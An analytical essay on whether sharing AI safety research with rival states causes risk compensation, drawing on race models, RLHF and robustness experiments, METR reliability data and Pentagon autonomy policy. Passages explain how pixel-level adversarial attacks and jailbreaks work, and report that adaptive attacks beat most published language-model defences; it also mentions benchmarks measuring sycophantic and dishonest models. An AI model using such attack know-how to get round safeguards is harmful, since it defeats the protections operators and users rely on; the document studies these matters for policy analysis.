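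Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States later went ahead with its first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in the meantime, which alone could explain the haste.

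In the basic model, only the winner's safety choices matter. Two countries with drone fleets would both cause accidents, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's choices matter. Each state then bears all of the performance loss from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it chooses less safety. If the two states' choices matter equally, *η* is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses 55 per cent as much safety as in the basic model, unless it was already choosing the maximum there.

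#### How steep the trade-off is

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets this trade-off vary. In its model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the computing power used for safety and are inversely proportional to performance raised to the power *θ*. If a system has a 10 per cent risk of disaster, its odds of avoiding one are 9 to 1. When *θ* is 1, doubling its performance halves those odds and raises the risk to about 18 per cent. The risk rises to about 31 per cent when *θ* is 2 and does not change when *θ* is 0.

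*θ* can also be negative, which means that better performance makes a system easier to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this may happen when only safe systems perform well in the market, since few people would buy a self-driving car unless it was both capable and safe. But they expect a trade-off when performance depends on where the owner uses the system, for example on city streets as well as motorways. The drone method may combine the two cases, since it improves safety and aim together, but the rival can gain still more by flying in worse conditions.

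The steepness of the trade-off also affects whether helping a competitor catch up is safe. Jensen and colleagues study subsidies for computing power, which, like shared research, can narrow the gap between competitors. When the trade-off is steep, narrowing the gap encourages both to cut corners on safety, and it is better to help the more productive one, which can then be more careful. When the trade-off is slight or absent, the competitors stay safe even if they are close.

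A leader could also offer to share some technology with a competitor if the competitor leaves the race. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains from such a deal. The deal would prevent compensation if the leader could check that the competitor had stopped.

### Newer models

Most of these results give the direction of an effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also calculates the size of compensation, but only for an illustrative scenario. Three laboratories race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to improving capability, while safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent. A faster laboratory has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. In the starting case, each uses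 half of its computing power to improve capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

Gan then makes safety research 25 per cent more productive. The laboratories respond by raising the share spent on capability to 61 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 66 per cent. It would have fallen to 63 per cent if they had kept their old pace. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. The laboratories speed up because delay helps mainly by giving them time to gain safety knowledge, and when less danger remains, another month of delay reduces it by slightly less.

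Decisiveness has a much larger effect in Gan's scenario. Halving it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, while doubling it raises the chance to 81 per cent, with every laboratory devoting all the computing power it can to capability. These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's worked example and chose the level of decisiveness that would make the laboratories race at the assumed pace.

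Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the kind of safety progress matters. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of advance between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk until either firm passes the threshold, after which both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

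In the simplest version, the danger beyond the threshold has a constant rate, *λ*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing at full speed is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, and two firms at the threshold cannot sustain a permanent agreement to stay there. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and full-speed racing is not. Between these values, either outcome is possible.

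When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so a danger of 0.45 leads to a race. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same danger supports restraint, because a firm gives up less by keeping to the threshold when the threshold moves quickly.

A method that makes an overambitious system less deadly has the opposite effect. If it cuts the danger from 0.45 to 0.15 while *g* remains 0.8, the firms are back below the lower cut-off. Firms that had avoided risk by staying at the threshold would now race past it. Risk rises here without the winner-selection formula that Trager and colleagues' model requires, so the "highly unlikely" verdict does not automatically apply to every model. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

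### What people do when an activity becomes safer

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some that returned to Peltzman's question, found little or no compensation. Modeling Cooperation think that, for seat belts and bicycle helmets, compensation usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. On this evidence, a sender should expect to lose part but not all of the accident reduction.

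Compensation is hard to measure because it may take time. Drivers have to notice that their cars are safer before they change their habits, and governments may raise speed limits years later. A count of accidents soon after a safety measure would miss these changes. The same could happen with shared research. A rival's accident rate might fall at first, then rise again once its commanders learned what the improved drones could do.

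Evidence from seat belts may also be a poor guide to a race between states. An ordinary driver gains only a few minutes by driving faster, so most drivers are close to the performance limit in the trade-off model. Racing drivers can win by going slightly faster than the others, and studies of the American stock-car series NASCAR, by Sobel and Nesbit in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010, provide some of the strongest evidence of compensation. This difference supports the claim that people compensate more in decisive contests. An armed force that could win a battle by using its drones slightly more boldly resembles a racing driver more than a force guarding a quiet border does.

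Road accidents also show that a safety measure may benefit some people while putting others at greater risk. A seat belt protects the driver wearing it, but if the driver goes faster as a result, the added danger falls partly on pedestrians. A safety method could likewise protect a rival's own troops and encourage missions that endanger foreign airliners. Total deaths might fall even as *L*, the sender's share of the benefit, became negative.

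*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests competitors' behaviour more directly, in a laboratory. Pairs of participants played a simplified race, choosing between a safe and an unsafe option. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and participants were more likely to keep choosing it after both had done so. This agrees with Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a competitor may gamble when it is behind. But the participants were individuals playing for themselves, so the result may not apply to governments, which have advisers, rules and much more to lose.

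Those rules may matter more than the models imply. The models assume that whoever sets the level of risk weighs safety against performance and adjusts that level when the tradeoff improves. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that this describes a conscientious developer in a hurry, but not one that adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. An air force, for example, might fly its drones only in weather that a review board has approved. Better software would then prevent accidents, but the air force would not fly riskier missions until the board changed its rules.

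## Experiments on whether safety methods make AI more capable

Some safety methods change an AI system's performance directly, before anybody decides whether to take more risk. Researchers can check for this by testing the same system with and without the method.

A safety method may make an AI system more capable (a "capability externality"), make it more useful without adding to its abilities, or make it worse at its ordinary work. The invented figures below show how each result might look for a drone's image-recognition program.

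| | Correct on clear images | Correct on disguised vehicles | Errors the program flags as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Greater general capability | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| Greater usefulness, same capability | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Robustness at a cost in performance | 84% | 65% | 20% |

A single method can produce more than one of these results. An air force whose enemies use camouflage might accept the loss in the last row. To credit any difference to the method, researchers also have to keep the system's size, training data and computing power the same, which comparisons between different companies' products rarely do.

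### Training from human feedback

The best-known experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a capability externality, fits that description only partly.

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably make it do what its user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried to correct this in GPT-3, a model built by the American company OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

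1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers with higher scores. This step needed no further human ratings.

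The team called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, so prompting could close part of the gap without any new training.

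GPT-3 is weak by the standards of 2026, but the experiment is still useful because models of the same size differed only in their training on human data. Raters judged how well each model did what customers had asked, which is a measure of usefulness. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training.

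A preference for the small model is weak evidence of its abilities, as results on a narrower task show. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when given written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time, so training from feedback had not given it the abilities of the large model.

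Later work found that the effect depends on a model's size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported that small models did worse on many standard tests after similar training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. This suggests that training made existing abilities easier to use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave average exam scores of 73.7 per cent before training from feedback and 74.0 per cent after it.

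The third step can add ability if developers replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where such checks are possible. But reinforcement learning is older than its use with human feedback, so not all of these gains can be counted as a by-product of safety research.

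### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared scores across many models to see whether safety and capability tend to improve together, which experiments on one method cannot show. They worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order,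 zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

| What the test examines | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
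| Quality of conversation, graded to match human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |

A high correlation between capability and safety scores does not show that a method for raising the safety score would make a model more capable. Capability may instead raise the safety score, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions. A rival could then raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, whether or not anyone shares safety research with it. In that case, sharing the research would give away little but also prevent few failures.

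Sycophancy is different because larger models were more sycophantic. A method that fixed it would give the rival an improvement that extra computing power would not bring. It might also have military uses, since a general planning an attack needs an AI adviser that will point out flaws in the plan. A low or negative correlation therefore shows only that a property is distinct from general capability, and a method that improves the property could still be harmful to share.

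Whether a property looks distinct from capability can depend on how researchers measure it. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration on a general-knowledge test. Root mean squared calibration error had a 20 per cent correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation.

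To see why, consider two programs that estimate the probability that an aircraft is civilian, when half of all the aircraft are. The first always gives 50 per cent, while the second gives 100 per cent for every civilian aircraft and zero for every military one. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which is 0.25 for the first program and zero for the second. The Brier score therefore improves with a program's ability to tell the aircraft apart as well as with its calibration.

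The low correlation for calibration error suggests that engineers could make the drone more usable in this way without a capability externality. Ren and colleagues found that average calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher in chat models than in models not trained for conversation, so this training may make calibration worse.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for current systems. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measured honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports the idea that some safety properties do not improve with scale, though it is not an independent replication.

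### The cost of resisting attack

Making a program robust to deliberate attack can more clearly reduce its capability. An image-recognition program turns the brightness of each pixel into a score for every possible label. An attacker who has a copy of the program can calculate whether making a given pixel slightly lighter or darker would lower the score for the correct label. Adjusting thousands of pixels in this way can change the program's answer, even if each adjustment is too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, gives a famous example. A program correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, but after an invisible change it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

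The standard defence, adversarial training, creates attacks like these during training and teaches the program the correct answers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017) tested this defence on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent but cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent.

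On these figures, the defended program makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 16 per cent of its images come from an attacker. A factory inspecting its own products would do better without the defence. An armed force might well choose it, but its enemies would use paint and netting rather than change individual pixels, so the threshold in the field could be very different.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras and colleagues, offers an explanation. Suppose a program can use one strong clue, which is right 95 per cent of the time, or many faint clues, which together are right more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can reverse the faint clues but cannot change the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a program's ordinary error rate is *δ* and the strong clue is right with probability *p*, its accuracy under attack is at most *δ* × *p*/(1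 − *p*). A program with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore be right on at most 0.01 × 19 = 19 per cent of attacked images. One that uses only the strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack. In this example, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by four points, and better engineering cannot prevent the loss.

Real images may contain more strong clues than early programs learned to use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported about 94 per cent accuracy on the ordinary photographs and 74 per cent under attack, using far more computing power and artificially generated training images. Programs without the defence can exceed 99 per cent on the ordinary photographs, so the defence still reduced accuracy, though by less than before.

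Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerned language models. People attack these with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate programs to screen a model's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, these programs cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computing power used by 23.7 per cent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of its developers' baseline version. Defences like these don't change what the model knows, and the computing power they need can fall quickly.

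Defences for language models may also offer less protection than they first appear to. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A rival that received one of these defences could trust a system that an enemy could still manipulate.

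### From understanding models to redesigning them

Interpretability research is the study of how an AI system reaches its answers. It does not alter the system, but engineers can use the findings to design better systems.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examines induction heads, parts of language models that repeat patterns from earlier in a text. If a text mentions "Captain Ortega" and "Captain" later appears again, an induction head finds the earlier mention and raises the chance of "Ortega" as the next word. The paper presents evidence that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

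The discovery soon helped people design faster models. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with the others and so needs a lot of computation when the text is long. Designs that needed less computation existed but handled language less well. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested them on small recall tasks, including one based on induction heads, and found that they were poor at recalling earlier words and comparing them with later ones. It then introduced a design that could do both. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli and colleagues, 2023) continued this work with a design that matched the quality of a standard model using 20 per cent less computing power for training, on texts of about 2,000 words or word fragments. On texts 32 times as long, the design's core operation ran 100 times faster than an optimised form of attention.

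This is a capability externality, since a developer can use the savings to train a larger model. It might help China more than the United States, because American export controls restrict Chinese access to the most advanced chips. But interpretability was only one source of these designs. Researchers had used recall tasks before anyone described induction heads, and the designers might have found the same weakness without that discovery. A fair estimate of the externality would count only the time the discovery saved.

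### Ability and reliability

The experiments above mostly report average scores, but an owner who depends on a system also needs to know how often it will fail at a particular job. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, has published the best-known measurements of the gap between the two.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI systems' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR first times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an even chance of success. Task length is a measure of difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

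On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. METR (2026) later added tasks and re-estimated its figures, so these horizons are not directly comparable with newer results.

Even 80 per cent would be a poor record for a weapon or a hospital. METR's curve makes the odds of success depend on the logarithm of the task's length. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two published points imply

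chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/289)^0.585),

where *t* is the human time in minutes. Extending this curve gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90 per cent and about 7 seconds at 99 per cent. These are illustrations, and METR does not publish a 99 per cent figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the answer.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives reason to distrust the extension. It reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Within that range, giving a system shorter tasks may therefore do little to make it more dependable.

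Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50 per cent success does not measure reliable performance at all. METR responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown in similar ways, so horizons at higher success rates probably will too. Both points can be right, because a system may improve quickly at every level of reliability and still be too unreliable for a given job.

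#### Inconsistency and inability

A system with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a system always succeeds on a third of its tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, so that its overall success rate is 50 per cent. A method that made it succeed every time on the mixed third would raise the rate to 67 per cent. A method that only warned operators which tasks the system always fails would let them give those tasks to people, and the system would succeed on 75 per cent of the tasks it still attempted. The warning adds no ability, but it may do more than the improved consistency to persuade a cautious owner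 to use the system.

On long tasks, reliability and capability become harder to separate. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed in 37 per cent of its attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed in 90 per cent. A safety method that made each step slightly more reliable would therefore let the system complete much longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, concluded that greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes were main causes of the growth in time horizons. It did not measure how much of this growth came from safety research.

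#### The newest figures

AI models improved so quickly in 2026 that METR's tasks became too easy to measure them precisely. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The model's 80 per cent horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

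METR responded in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports that progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, but that models did less well on tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

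Company records show a similar gap in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring a model's training to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

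Naam estimates from company data that AI agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times outsiders it hires, who may take much longer than an expert who knows the project. Naam also had to adjust the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Still, his comparison gives reason to doubt that a system will be as dependable at work as it was in a test.

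### From the laboratory to the field

Battles differ from METR's tasks in ways that METR has identified. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work. The tasks do not involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. A drone in combat faces an opponent trying to deceive it, has limited fuel and ammunition, and cannot take back a strike on an airliner. Any of these differences could make a method less useful than its test scores suggest. But a robustness method could be more useful in battle than in a test, because an enemy will look for the weakness that the method removes.

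Results from one kind of work are also a poor guide to results in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to other areas, including self-driving cars and using ordinary computer programs. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A method that makes software agents dependable enough to sell may therefore do little to improve AI systems used in factories or hospitals.

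Experiments also cannot show whether an air force would have fielded the same drone without the method, and the size of the usability effect depends on that.

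## Evidence from armed forces: spending, policy and surveys

An armed force will not use a new AI system if its failure rate is above some limit, even if nobody has written that limit down. Suppose sharing a safety method with a rival would reduce its drones' harmful errors from 10 to 2 in every 1,000 flights. The effect of sharing then depends on how many errors the rival's commanders will accept.

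| Most errors accepted per 1,000 flights | Without the method | With the method | Main effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drones stay grounded | Drones stay grounded | None yet |
| 5 | Drones stay grounded | Drones fly | Usability effect |
| 20 | Drones fly | Drones fly | Accident effect, with better aim |

The method affects whether the rival flies the fleet only if the limit is at least 2 but below 10. Most public evidence about such limits comes from the United States, whose rules and court cases are easier to read than China's or Russia's. A rival may be more or less cautious than the United States.

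### American rules on testing

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Even so, Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

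Both kinds of weapon must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic trials. The trials must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for instructions. Testers would therefore have to try the image-recognition drone against netting and smoke as well as in clear air.

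Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check that trials assessed reliability under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approval, which limits risk compensation.

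The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, operators' mistakes and deliberate enemy actions such as jamming and decoys. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive rules out achieving this by never engaging targets. A drone that held its fire whenever the air was hazy would avoid shooting down airliners, but it might not meet the standard. A method that helped it meet the standard would probably make it more effective as well as safer.

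Many systems never face the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The whole directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a program that only helps staff officers plan a campaign. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, which would mean that it had rejected none as unreliable in its first seven years. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the exemptions covered everything anybody wanted.

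Some caution came from a misunderstanding of policy. In 2021 an American colonel who worked on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise every engagement. He was wrong, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research institute. An officer who believed this would hold back even a perfectly reliable weapon, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that it was unreliable.

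### What the Pentagon pays for

Spending gives some idea of whether armed forces think unreliable AI is a problem worth solving, and why. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has run several programmes on the subject for rather different purposes.

Assured Autonomy looked for ways to guarantee the safety of vehicles and aircraft that rely on machine learning, both during design and in operation. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft while separate monitors checked the system's safety. The monitors kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects. This method guards against accidents, and an airline could use it as readily as an air force.

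Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, dealt with attacks like the altered panda picture. Its researchers released a platform for testing defences, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a collection of photographs with printed patches designed to fool object-recognition software. Anyone can download these, including Chinese weapons engineers. The agency's job is to keep the American military ahead, yet it chose to publish robustness research, presumably because it expected outside researchers to improve the tools or thought that rivals could build their own.

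DARPA's later SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) has a less ambiguous purpose. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and find their weaknesses before a real opponent does. The programme's main justification is that these systems should work in combat, though civilians might also benefit if the team found a fault that made a drone mistake an airliner for a bomber.

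These programmes show that the Pentagon values robustness as a military asset, and a rival's armed forces are likely to value it for the same reasons. They don't show that commanders were waiting for the research before fielding drones, since an air force would also pay to fix drones it had already fielded.

### Speed against testing

The AI strategy that the Department of War issued in January 2026 suggests a high tolerance for error. In it, Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that his staff must eliminate, alongside obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little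 time for realistic trials. In a speech reported by Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, he said that barriers in testing were "now treated as operational risks".

Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board might be able to waive its testing rules, although the strategy does not mention the directive. A statute would be harder to avoid, and in June 2026 two Democratic senators proposed a bill that would write requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law (Coons and Reed, 2026). The bill would also establish a policy on "maximizing autonomy" in the armed forces, so its sponsors evidently think rapid adoption and compulsory testing are compatible.

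Hegseth ordered officials to track the speed of deployment, but he also asked for measures of "mission impact". A critic in Inkstick, an online magazine on security policy, concluded that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is slightly overstated, because a system that kept failing would presumably score badly on mission impact. However, a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights could escape such measures for years.

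The strategy also covers far more than weapons. One of its seven leading projects gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, and another automates office work. A department may accept frequent errors in a draft memo but very few in a targeting program. There are signs of caution even with software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

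Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has said the department historically deployed too little AI. Most of the obstacles in Hegseth's list are administrative, which suggests that the department was not mainly waiting for more dependable systems. A method for recognising airliners in haze would not speed up hiring or get one office to share its data with another. It might shorten testing, because a drone that fails less often needs fewer repairs and repeat trials.

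#### Plans for weapons

Other American documents deal with weapons more directly. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the president ordered the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, then described a revised doctrine on how the military picks its targets. The doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates it while a person monitors. It states that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

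That sentence gives the enemy's progress as a reason for autonomy without setting a level of reliability that must be reached first. Under the same doctrine, however, commanders should avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements suggest that the military expects to need autonomous weapons but has not yet decided how reliable they must be. The policy may soon change, since a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomy in weapons.

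On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new way of buying equipment that emphasises "rapid testing and fielding". The Army plans to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems so that units have them by the 2028 fiscal year. Two months after the project started, its leaders set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

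If these dates hold, they count against the idea that reliability is the main constraint, because Hegseth and the Army chose them without knowing how reliable the systems would be by then. But poor trial results could still delay a vehicle or restrict it to simpler missions, and in that case a shared safety method would make that vehicle more usable.

#### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that advocates of military AI are lowering safety limits to suit the technology. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000, which he considered comparable to the risks people normally accept in everyday life. He thought engineers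 should estimate the risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that second job and use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker standards. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", meaning that the groups borrow engineers' terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but drop the strict requirements behind them. They also reject average human performance as a benchmark for military AI, because machines fail differently and less predictably than people do.

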